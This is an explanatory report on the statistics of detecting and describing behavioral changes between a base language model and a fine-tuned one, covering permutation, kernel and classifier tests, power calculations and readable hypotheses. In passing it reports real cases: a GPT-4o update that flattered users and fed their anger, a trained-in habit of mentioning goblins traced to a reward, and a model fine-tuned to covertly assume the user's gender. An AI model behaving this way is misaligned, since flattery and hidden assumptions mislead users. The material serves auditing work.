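# Detecting and Describing Behavioral Differences Between Language Models: Statistical Power and Interpretability

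## Comparing two models as a statistical question

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers often modify a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), compressing it to save money, or editing particular facts in or out. They then need to find out what changed besides what they intended, by comparing the behavior of the base model (before the modification) with that of the modified model (after it).

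Researchers have compared models in two ways. In the first, they collect responses from both models and use a statistical test to calculate whether the two collections differ by more than chance would produce. Such tests can detect very small changes, but they return little more than a number. In the second, another language model reads the responses and describes how they differ, in a sentence such as "the modified model gives riskier financial advice". This kind of sentence is called a natural-language hypothesis. It is easy to read, but it may be false, or true but irrelevant.

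### Responses as samples

A language model will usually answer differently when asked the same thing twice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace this to how a model writes, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. To turn these scores into probabilities, it divides each score by a setting called the temperature, T, takes the exponential of the result, and divides that by the sum of all the exponentials. A decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

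Their toy case is a customer-service agent with four possible next moves, which are looking up the order (scored 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and refusing (−1.0). At T = 1, these scores give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same model and prompt, a decoder that always takes the top token looks up the order every time, while one that samples at T = 1 escalates for about one customer in five. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 0.453. Since every chosen token feeds into the next step, one early difference can change the rest of the response.

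A model with fixed sampling settings has a distribution of responses to each prompt, and any single response is one draw from it. Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of the variation. Computers round when they add, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which depends on which other requests the server is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting error in the last digit is enough to flip the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

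Reading one reply from each of two models side by side is therefore close to worthless as a way to compare them. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, and one of them called it a huge problem "that a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

What would it mean, then, for two models to behave alike? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give a definition that most of the later work can use. Fix a prompt bank, meaning a set collection of prompts, and let π(x) be the share of the bank that prompt x takes up. Write P(y | x) for the probability that one model answers x with the response y, and Q(y | x) for the other model. The models behave alike if

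π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every response y,

with both models on the same decoding settings and the same maximum length.

The π(x) on both sides is the most important part of the equation because it limits the comparison to prompts in the bank. For any other prompt, π(x) is zero and the equation becomes 0 = 0, whatever the two models do. Two models can therefore be equal over a bank of cooking questions and still differ in any way on medical questions. The length limit also restricts the comparison. If it stops at 50 tokens, it misses a change that appears only in the closing paragraph of a longer response.

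This limit matters in practice. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of the paper's two methods found the assumption using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, because few of those prompts gave the model a reason to reveal it. Prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning can sometimes reveal a change, however. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, their test detected the change from prompts that asked the model to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. Fine-tuning tends to affect behavior beyond its target, but there is no guarantee that a given set of prompts will show those effects.

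### A test small enough to do by hand

Suppose we sample five replies to the prompt "How do I clear a blocked drain?" from the base model and five from the modified model, then count how many warn against mixing cleaning chemicals. Four of the base model's replies include the warning, and none of the modified model's do.

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that both models produce the same distribution of responses. If it is true, the labels "base" and "modified" on these ten replies carry no information, and all four warnings fell on one side by chance. There are 252 ways to split ten replies into two groups of five. In 6 of them, all four warnings land in the base group, since the fifth place can go to any of the six replies without a warning. In another 6, they all land in the modified group. So 12 of the 252 splits, or 4.8%, produce a gap at least as large as the observed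 one. This share is the permutation p-value.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the general procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a significance level, the risk of a false alarm that one is willing to run. The usual choice is 5%.
2. Compute a statistic from the two samples. Here it is the gap in the number of warnings, which is 4.
3. Compute the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.
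4. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level.

The drain example is barely significant, with a p-value of 4.8% against a threshold of 5%. If one of the modified model's replies had included a warning, the p-value would have been 52/252, about 21%, and the difference would not have been significant.

A false positive occurs when a test rejects the null hypothesis even though the models are the same, and the significance level caps how often this happens. A false negative occurs when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis even though the models differ. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative for a difference of a given kind and size. Suppose the base model truly warns 70% of the time and the modified model 10%, a drop large enough to matter for safety. With five replies from each model, the test has a power of about 37%. With ten replies from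 each, its power rises to about 67%.

Ten replies from each model can be split into two piles of ten in 184,756 ways, so in practice a program shuffles the labels at random about a thousand times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. The same method works with measures other than the count of warnings. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies it to the probabilities that a commercial service returns for the first token of its reply, to detect when a provider changes the model. Kernel tests instead use the average similarity of responses within and between the two piles, and classifier tests use the accuracy of a program trained to tell the piles apart.

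People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association published a formal warning, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Three of its points apply when comparing two models. A p-value of 4.8% means that if the models were the same, data at least as extreme as those observed would occur 4.8% of the time; it is not the probability that the models are the same. A small p-value does not mean the difference is large, because even a tiny difference will produce one with enough samples. A large p-value is not evidence that nothing changed.

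The last mistake is the dangerous one in an audit. The five-reply test above is more likely to miss than to detect a fall in the rate of safety warnings from 70% to 10%, so a developer who takes a non-significant result as evidence that nothing is wrong is reassured without good reason.

### Do they differ, how, and does it matter?

"Has the model changed?" combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the models differ at all, how they differ, and whether the difference matters.

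After fine-tuning, the answer to the first question, whether the models differ at all, is almost certainly yes. Training changed the model's weights, so some probabilities have shifted and the null hypothesis is, strictly speaking, false. A test can still show whether the difference is large enough to stand out from sampling noise with this bank and this many replies, which keeps people from building theories on a handful of odd replies. The first question matters more to customers of a commercial service. Gao and colleagues designed their test for users who cannot know whether a company has quietly compressed or replaced the model they pay for, so simply learning that it differs is useful to them.

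Answering the second question requires a description of the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it within days. The testers had noticed a real difference, but their description was too vague for anyone to count instances of it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results.

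A later case at OpenAI went better because the difference was specific enough to count. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and that a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. After a further jump with GPT-5.4, staff found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They traced the habit to a reward used in training that personality, which scored answers with goblins or gremlins above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI then dropped the reward and filtered the training data.

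The third question, whether a difference matters, depends on what people use the model for and what they stand to lose, which no test statistic measures. By OpenAI's own account, the 175% rise in mentions of goblins didn't matter much, at least at first. A rise of a few percentage points in dangerous medical advice, however, would be a reason to stop a release.

### What makes a result interpretable

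The result of a comparison is interpretable if a person can read it, use it to predict new cases, and act on it. This is a weaker requirement than explaining the inner workings of a model, which is what "interpretability" refers to in much of AI research.

A description of how two models differ can sound right without helping anyone predict what the models will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation this way with human participants. Only two clearly helped, each in just one type of test, and participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them. One way to test a description such as "the modified model gives riskier financial advice" is to show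 it to people with two unlabeled replies to a new question about pensions, and see whether they pick out the modified model more often than chance.

The sentence also has to be general enough to apply broadly and specific enough for a developer to act on. Kempf and colleagues give "Model A uses '|' more often" as an example that is too narrow, and "Model A produces better responses" as one that is too vague.

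*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls an insight actionable if it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and gives it more weight if the proposed action is concrete and someone has tested that it works. By that standard, a p-value of 0.001 alone supports only the decision to keep looking. A natural-language hypothesis that holds up on new prompts can support several decisions, such as removing a batch of training examples, adding a check before release, or holding the model back.

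### An assistant that got shorter and slightly worse

People who fine-tune a model measure whether they reached their goal. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, point out that the same training can also shift style, persona or coherence, which the benchmark for that goal won't measure. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that the unwanted behavior may appear only in rare contexts that nobody thought to test. A developer therefore needs all three answers. Without the first, they may investigate differences that are only noise. Without the second, they know something is wrong but can't fix it, and without the third, they have a list of differences but can't decide whether to release the model.

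Suppose a company fine-tunes a general assistant to draft brief answers to customer emails. It then runs the base model and the modified model, at the same sampling settings, on a set of everyday questions about topics such as health, money and repairs. The modified model's replies are shorter on almost every question. Harmful advice, meaning advice likely to injure people or cost them serious money if they follow it, has risen from 1% of replies to 4%.

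The shorter replies are easy to see and probably harmless, and the company may even have wanted them. The harmful advice matters more but is easy to miss, since someone who reads ten replies from the modified model will find no harmful advice about two times in three. For a service that sends a million such replies a day, an increase of three percentage points means 30,000 more pieces of harmful advice daily. A test of the first question can reject the null hypothesis because of the change in length alone. The team then learns only that the models differ, attributes this to having trained for brevity, and looks no further.

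The numbers in the example above are made up, but the same pattern occurs in real models. Kempf and colleagues examined a small open model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. After fine-tuning, its average reply fell from 496 tokens to 68. Their natural-language hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, roughly 17 out of 500, though it identified the correct model in every one of those cases.

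The 4% in the invented case is also an average over the prompt bank. If a tenth of the prompts are about money, the rate could be 31% on those and an unchanged 1% on the rest. If the bank had no money questions, the company would see only that its assistant's answers had become shorter.

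## Theory: what kernel and classifier tests can detect

The drain test counted warnings about mixing chemicals, so somebody had to think of those warnings first. Kernel and classifier tests are omnibus tests, which check for many kinds of difference at once without anyone having to specify them beforehand. How each test compares the two sets of replies determines which differences it can detect with a realistic number of replies.

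### From similarity to distance

A kernel is a function k that takes two replies and returns a number for how alike they are. Behind each kernel is a list of features, such as which word stands at each position. Multiplying the matching features of two replies and adding up the products gives their similarity. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average features of one model's replies and those of the other's. Its square depends only on similarities:

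MMD²(P, Q) = E k(y, y′) + E k(u, u′) − 2 E k(y, u)

Here y and y′ are two independent replies from the base model, u and u′ are two from the modified model, and E is the average over all the replies the models might give. If the models behave alike, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. If replies tend to resemble others from the same model more than those from the other model, the total is positive.

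*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives an equivalent definition of MMD that explains the word "maximum". A scoring function assigns a number to every possible reply, and MMD is the largest gap between the two models' average scores that any function in a limited class can produce. The kernel determines this class. Without the limit, a function could give 1 to every reply in the base sample and 0 to every other reply, and so show a difference between almost any two samples, even if both came from the same model.

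In practice we only have a sample of N replies from each model. Gao and colleagues estimate MMD² by averaging over the pairs in the sample, without comparing any reply with itself:

1/(N(N − 1)) × [Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ)] − 2/N² × Σ k(yᵢ, uⱼ)

The first two sums run over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j, and the last over all N² pairs of a base reply and a modified reply.

Suppose each model gives four short answers to the question about the blocked drain:

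| Base model | Modified model |
|---|---|
| Use hot water | Try hot water |
| Use baking soda | Try some vinegar |
| Use a plunger | Try your plumber |
| Use drain cleaner | Try bent wire |

The kernel here counts the positions at which two replies have the same word. Any two base replies share only the opening "Use", and any two modified replies share only "Try", so the average similarity within each model is 1. Of the 16 pairs of one base and one modified reply, only "Use hot water" and "Try hot water" have matching words, and they have two, so the average similarity between the models is 2/16 = 0.125. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.75.

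We use the same permutation procedure as before to find out whether 1.75 is large. There are 70 ways to split the eight replies into two groups of four. Only the true split and its mirror image, which swaps the two groups, give 1.75, and no other split exceeds 0.58. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With three replies from each model, there would be only 20 splits. Since the mirror image always ties with the original, the p-value could never fall below 2/20, or 10%, however different the replies were.

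For larger samples, a program can shuffle the labels at random, and it needs to compute the similarities only once because the replies stay the same. Anyone who can sample freely from the base model can instead draw both samples from it many times and see how large the estimate gets when there is no difference. Gao and colleagues note that the permutation procedure avoids these extra samples but may have less power.

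The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so 1,000 replies from each model give about two million pairs. Faster versions of the test use only some of the pairs and can lose a lot of power. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on deep learning with papers on statistical learning theory, at a significance level of 1%. The full MMD test had 88% power, and a fast version had 50%.

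With a prompt bank, Gao and colleagues set the similarity of two replies to zero unless both replies answer the same prompt. The overall MMD² is then the average of the prompts' individual MMD² values. If fine-tuning changed the replies to only one prompt in a bank of 25, the overall value is 1/25 of the value for that prompt, and the other 24 prompts contribute only noise.

### The choice of kernel

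The kernel in the drain example is the Hamming kernel, which Gao and colleagues apply to tokens instead of words. They compare it with two others. The exact-match kernel gives 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts how often each run of one or more consecutive words occurs in each reply, multiplies the two counts, and adds up the products for all the runs.

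On the drain replies, the all-substrings kernel gives nearly the same result as the Hamming kernel. "Use hot water" and "Try hot water" share three substrings ("hot", "water" and "hot water"), so MMD² is 2 − 2 × 3/16 = 1.625, and the p-value is again 2.9%. The exact-match kernel detects no difference because all eight replies are different. Every similarity between them is zero, so MMD² is zero for every possible split and the p-value is 100%.

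The exact-match kernel can detect some differences that the Hamming kernel cannot. Suppose a base model is asked what to cook and answers "boil eggs" half the time and "fry fish" the other half. After fine-tuning, it answers "boil fish" and "fry eggs" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, so the exact-match kernel detects the change. But each word is as common at each position as before, so the average Hamming features are identical and the Hamming MMD² is zero. Collecting more samples would not reveal the difference.

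| Kernel | What MMD² adds up | Drain replies (estimate) | Eggs and fish (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Squared differences in the probability of each whole reply | 0 | 1 |
| All substrings | Squared differences in the average count of each word or phrase | 1.625 | 1 |
| Hamming | Squared differences in the probability of each word at each position | 1.75 | 0 |

A kernel is universal if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The exact-match and all-substrings kernels are universal, but the Hamming kernel is not. Universal kernels seem appealing for audits because, with enough samples, a test that uses one will detect any difference between the distributions.

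The number of samples needed can be very large. The vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens, which allows more than 10²⁵⁵ different replies of 50 tokens. A model will only ever produce a tiny fraction of these, but that is still a large number. Suppose each model spreads its answers evenly over a million replies, and the two models have no replies in common. The exact-match MMD² is then only two in a million, even though the models could hardly differ more. The test can detect the difference only through duplicates, which occur within each model's sample but never across the two samples. We would need almost 1,200 replies from one model for an even chance of seeing at least one duplicate.

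The all-substrings kernel doesn't require whole replies to match, but most of the 1,275 substrings in a 50-token reply are long phrases that will never turn up again. It also gives common words far too much weight. Two replies that each use "the" six times get 36 points of similarity for it, but only one point for sharing a safety warning. Random variation in how often the models write "the" can therefore hide a real difference in the warnings.

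The Hamming kernel misses some differences but can detect others with fewer samples. Gao and colleagues argue that this is a good trade for detecting compression, watermarking or fine-tuning, because these usually change how often particular tokens appear at particular positions. In their experiments, the Hamming kernel needed fewer samples than either universal kernel to detect such changes. Those results may not apply to a model that has started giving the right advice to the wrong people, which is closer to the eggs and fish example.

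A kernel can also be much narrower. If the only feature is whether a reply contains a safety warning, MMD² is the squared difference between the two models' warning rates. For rates of 70% and 10%, MMD² is 0.36. If the two models have the same warning rate, MMD² is zero, however much their replies differ in other ways.

### Training a classifier

With a kernel test, somebody has to choose the features beforehand. A classifier can learn them from the replies. The classifier two-sample test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab has five steps:

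1. Label every reply from the base model 0 and every reply from the modified model 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the replies and set some of them aside as held-out data.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to estimate the probability that a reply came from the modified model.
4. Use it to sort the held-out replies, assigning a reply to the modified model if the estimate is above one half, and record the share it gets right.
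5. Compute the p-value by comparing this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the null hypothesis is true, the classifier has nothing to learn, so it gets each held-out reply right with probability 1/2. The number of correct answers out of n then has the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 37 held-out replies, guessing would get 24 or more right 4.9% of the time, so 24 correct answers are just enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

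The power follows from the same reasoning. Let the classifier's true accuracy be 1/2 + ε, and let z be the normal critical value, which is 1.645 for a 5% level. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the measured accuracy is above 1/2 + z/(2√n). The measured accuracy varies around 1/2 + ε with variance (1/4 − ε²)/n, so the probability that it clears the threshold is approximately

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

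where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

A classifier that is right 70% of the time has ε = 0.2. With 37 held-out replies, ε√n is 1.217. Subtracting z/2 (0.822) leaves 0.394, and dividing that by √0.21 (0.458) gives 0.86. Φ(0.86) is about 0.805, so the test has a power of about 80%. The exact binomial calculation gives 81%.

The number of replies needed rises steeply as the accuracy approaches one half:

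| True accuracy | Held-out replies for 80% power at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 617 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of held-out replies needed. These figures are totals for both models and exclude the replies used for training.

This creates a conflict when the supply of replies is limited. More training data makes the classifier more accurate, which raises ε, but every reply used for training is one fewer in n. Suppose a team has 200 replies in total, and its classifier improves with training as in this invented example:

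| Training replies | Held-out replies | True accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 60% | 82% |
| 100 | 100 | 65% | 92% |
| 160 | 40 | 67% | 70% |

The most accurate classifier gives the weakest test, because only 40 replies are left to test it on. The best split depends on how fast the classifier learns, which nobody knows in advance. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) proves that an even split is best for one simple family of linear classifiers when the samples from the two models are the same size. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a simple classifier needs less training data but misses complicated patterns. In their experiments, making the classifiers more flexible brought no significant improvement.

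Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, avoid splitting the data into training and test sets. A random forest is a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random draw from the data. Each reply is missing from the draws of about a third of the trees, and those trees can classify it as if it were new, so every reply can be used for both training and testing. However, the errors are no longer independent, so the binomial calculation no longer applies. Hediger and colleagues instead shuffle the labels many times and retrain the forest each time. In their simulations, this test had substantially more power than a held-out test.

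Shuffling also works with an ordinary train-and-test split, and Kim and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The first keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the labels of the held-out replies. The second shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier for every shuffle, which takes more computation but may give more power. Both keep the false positive rate below the chosen level. Kim and colleagues also show that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above one half by any fixed amount, the power of the test approaches 100% as the sample grows. Like universality, this result describes the limit of large samples, and the 51% row in the table shows how large a sample may be needed to get close to it.

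### What a classifier picks up

A classifier uses whatever separates the two samples most easily, which may be unrelated to what the developer cares about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this problem when they tested how realistic generated pictures of bedrooms and faces were. Using raw pixels, their tests distinguished real pictures from generated ones almost perfectly, regardless of how good the generated pictures looked to a person. The generators had left a faint checkerboard pattern in every image. The tests began to rank good generators above bad ones only after Lopez-Paz and Oquab replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

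For the assistant whose replies became shorter, a classifier could likewise rely on length alone and learn nothing about harmful advice. Cutting all replies to the same length would prevent this, but it would also remove any harmful advice that came after the cut.

Whether a kernel or classifier test is more powerful depends on how the samples differ. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers from five pairs of fields, a small neural network had 100% power for every pair, while the full MMD test had between 88% and 100%. Hediger and colleagues found that their random forest did well when individual features differed between the samples, even if only a few did. They also found that kernel tests could be the better choice when each feature was equally common in both samples and only the combinations differed, as in the eggs and fish example. This applies to kernels that respond to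 combinations, which the Hamming kernel does not.

Accuracy is also a crude summary of what a classifier has learned. A reply that the classifier assigns to the right model with 51% confidence counts the same as one it assigns with 99% confidence. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) compares accuracy tests with direct tests of a difference in means, and attributes part of the accuracy tests' loss of power to the small number of values that accuracy can take. With 37 held-out replies, for example, one more correct classification can lower the p-value from 9.4% to 4.9%, with no possible values in between.

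### Many dimensions

Before applying a kernel or a classifier, researchers often convert each reply into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called dimensions, meant to capture its meaning. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that kernel tests can lose power as the number of dimensions grows, contrary to a belief once common among statisticians.

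Whether power falls with dimension depends on how the two distributions differ in the added dimensions. Suppose two normal distributions have the same spread and their means are 1 apart in a single dimension. Each added dimension provides more evidence and makes the problem easier if the means are also 1 apart in it, but adds only noise if the distributions are identical in it. Earlier simulations used one design or the other without explaining the choice, and reached opposite conclusions.

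Reddi and colleagues propose to call a comparison across dimensions fair if the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays constant as dimensions are added. The divergence measures how much evidence an observation provides, on average, for telling two distributions apart. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every dimension and means a distance Δ apart, it is Δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and Δ = 1, it stays at 0.5 if the added dimensions are pure noise. If the means are instead 1 apart in each of d dimensions, Δ² equals d and the divergence rises to d/2, so only the design with added noise is fair in this sense.

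They then work out what happens to MMD in the fair design. A Gaussian kernel treats two points as similar if they are close together, and a setting called the bandwidth fixes what counts as close. The usual rule of thumb is to set it to the median distance between pairs of points. With a bandwidth of that order,

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (e σ² (d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For Δ = σ = 1, MMD² is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000, although each observation provides the same evidence. MMD² shrinks exponentially with d if the bandwidth is much smaller, and faster than 1/d if it is larger.

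The old belief came from a true result about estimation, that the error in an estimate of MMD² falls in proportion to 1/√n whatever the number of dimensions. But if the true value shrinks towards zero while the error stays the same, that value becomes harder to distinguish from zero. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, power fell as dimension increased at every bandwidth they tried.

They show this, partly with approximate formulas, for normal distributions and for Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. They note that a general proof is still missing. What is "fair" also depends on the expected change. If a model has become much terser, the embeddings of its outputs probably differ in many dimensions, so adding dimensions may well help to detect the change. A small rise in dangerous financial advice is more like a shift in one dimension among a thousand, and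 the warning applies to that kind of change.

Yan and Zhang (2022) show in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* which differences MMD can detect as the number of dimensions p and the total sample size N grow together. If N grows more slowly than √p, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. N has to grow faster for MMD to detect changes in how the dimensions vary together, and faster still for it to detect subtler features of the distribution. For p = 1,000, √p is about 32, which is within the range of sample sizes that people use for a single prompt. However, these results describe rates of growth, so 32 is not a sharp threshold.

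Their theorem covers smooth kernels that depend only on the distance between two points, including the Gaussian kernel, with a bandwidth suited to the number of dimensions. It also assumes the data are mixtures of independent components and that no single direction accounts for a large share of the variance. Text embeddings may well violate that last condition, since a change of topic can shift many coordinates at once.

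### The price of going through a classifier

Identifying which model wrote each reply is harder than deciding whether two sets of replies differ. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016), an early draft of the paper by Kim and colleagues, quotes the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's rule: "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step." A classifier test breaks this rule, so one might expect it to need far more data than a direct test.

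Kim and colleagues calculate the loss of power exactly for one case. Both samples come from normal distributions in d dimensions, with the same known covariance (the pattern in which the dimensions vary together) and possibly different means. There are n observations, half from each distribution, and d grows in proportion to n. The distance ρ between the means, measured relative to the spread, is small. A linear classifier trains on half the data and classifies the other half.

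They compare it with the minimax power, the best that any test can guarantee against the least favorable pair of distributions at a given distance. For large samples, the two are

best possible test: Φ(nρ²/√(32d) − z)

classifier accuracy: Φ(nρ²/√(32πd) − z)

The formulas differ only by the π under the root. In both, n has to grow in proportion to √d to keep the power constant, so a hundred times as many dimensions require ten times as much data. Statisticians therefore call the accuracy test rate-optimal. This is surprising because the classifier's accuracy in this setting approaches 50% as the sample grows. The classifier becomes nearly useless for sorting single observations, but its small advantage over chance is still detectable across many of them.

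The accuracy test needs √π (about 1.77) times as much data as the best test to reach the same power. By the formula, the accuracy test has about 40% power at the sample size where the best test has 80%. Kim and colleagues find the same factor for some classifiers that don't know the covariance, comparing each with the direct test that makes the same simplification.

Part of the loss comes from using half of the data for training, and part from reducing each prediction to right or wrong. The loss can be avoided. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) uses the same kind of linear classifier but replaces accuracy with a regression statistic. When the differences in means are small and the covariance is shared, this test matches the large-sample power of Hotelling's T², the classical test for a difference in several means at once. In the paper's simulations, tests based on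 accuracy had less power.

Replies from a language model are not normally distributed, so 1.77 is not a reliable figure for the penalty of using a classifier test on text. In *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) prove that some classifier reaches the best possible rate, or nearly so, in more general cases, including arbitrary distributions over a finite set of outcomes and distributions with smooth densities. However, their results ignore constant factors, and even a test with the best possible rate can be of little use. If every distinct reply counts as a separate outcome, there are so many outcomes that no test can guarantee much in the worst case.

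Their proof also implies that the most accurate classifier does not always give the most powerful test. Power depends on how much more often the classifier picks out replies from one model than from the other, and it helps if the classifier picks out few replies overall.

The assistant whose rate of harmful advice rose from 1% to 4% shows why. Suppose a classifier recognizes harmful advice perfectly and assigns a reply to the modified model only if it contains some. It is right about 4% of the modified model's replies and 99% of the base model's, an accuracy of 51.5%. By the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the test would need about 6,900 held-out replies for 80% power. But that formula assumes the predictions vary as much as coin tosses, and these hardly vary because the classifier predicts the base model almost every time. Hediger and colleagues calculate the noise from the error rates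 on the two models separately, which lowers the requirement to about 670 held-out replies.

The figure of 670 replies assumes a classifier that can already detect harmful advice. A classifier trained from scratch has to learn to detect it from the training data, where 100 replies from the modified model contain only about four pieces of harmful advice, while nearly all of them differ in length from the original model's replies.

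Kim and colleagues recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and richly structured but nobody can specify the difference in advance. They recommend a test designed for a particular difference when data are scarce and an analyst can say precisely which difference would matter.

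## Theory: what is lost and gained by testing one readable feature

To test a natural-language hypothesis such as "the modified model gives more harmful advice", we check each reply for harmful advice and ignore everything else about it. This discards information, but it can also reduce the number of replies needed, because most of what we ignore is noise.

### A description can only lose information

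We can treat the hypothesis as a yes/no question h about a reply. P(h) is the share of the base model's replies where the answer is yes, and Q(h) is the same share for the modified model. For the email assistant and the question "does this reply contain harmful advice?", P(h) is 1% and Q(h) is 4%.

The total variation distance between the models adds up the differences over every possible reply:

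TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

With a prompt bank, y stands for a prompt together with its reply. The distance is 0 if the models behave alike and 1 if they never give the same reply to the same prompt. No question can have a gap larger than this distance:

1. The gap Q(h) − P(h) is the sum of Q(y) − P(y) over the replies for which the answer is yes.
2. Some of these terms may be negative. Leaving them out can only make the sum larger.
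3. Now add the positive terms for replies where the answer is no. The sum can only grow again, and it now covers every reply that the modified model gives more often than the base model.
4. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so what the modified model gains on these replies it loses on the others. The gains are therefore half of Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is TV(P, Q).

Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for P(h) − Q(h), so |P(h) − Q(h)| ≤ TV(P, Q). The limit also holds for a judge that makes random errors or answers with a probability instead of yes or no.

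The question "is the modified model more likely than the base model to give this reply?" always reaches the limit, but its answer doesn't show how the models differ. Readable questions usually have a smaller gap. In the cooking example, the base model answers "boil eggs" or "fry fish" and the modified model answers "boil fish" or "fry eggs", so the distance is 1. The question "does the reply mention eggs?" has a gap of 0, while "is the reply 'boil eggs' or 'fry fish'?" has a gap of 1.

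The models are therefore at least as far apart as the gap in the tested feature, but a small gap doesn't rule out large differences in the rest of their behavior. The email assistant's gap in harmful advice is only 0.03, but the distance between the models is close to 1 because nearly all the replies became shorter.

### Why a narrow test can need less data

The total variation distance does not determine how many replies a test needs. An omnibus test has to check every feature for differences, and even the unchanged ones vary from reply to reply.

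Suppose we describe each reply by 1,000 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning shifts one of them by 0.5. An analyst who knows which one shifted can compare its average in the two models' replies, and needs about 50 replies from each model for 80% power at the 5% level. An analyst who doesn't know which one shifted needs about 900 replies from each, according to the formula that Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman give for the best possible test.

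### Counting harmful replies

For the email assistant, we need a sample large enough to detect the rise from 1% to 4% with 80% power. We use a one-sided test at the 5% level, which detects only increases.

With n replies from each model, the observed gap varies around the true gap with variance [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n, where p and q are the true rates. The square root of this variance is the standard error. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the observed gap is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To get over that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. Solving for n gives

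n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The first factor is 6.18. The two variance terms, 0.0099 and 0.0384, add up to 0.0483, and the squared gap is 0.0009, so n is about 332 replies from each model. We would expect about 3 harmful replies from the base model and 13 from the modified model. The normal approximation is rough for such small counts, and an exact permutation test needs between 350 and 400 replies.

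The test needs relatively few replies because the behavior is rare. For a rise from 50% to 53%, which is also a gap of three points, the variance terms add up to 0.499 and the test needs about 3,430 replies from each model.

An accuracy test on the same feature also needs about 3,430 replies from each model. The best rule assigns a reply to the modified model only if it contains harmful advice, and it is right just 51.5% of the time. This accuracy is 0.015 above chance, and with ε at that value, the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab requires about 6,870 held-out replies in total.

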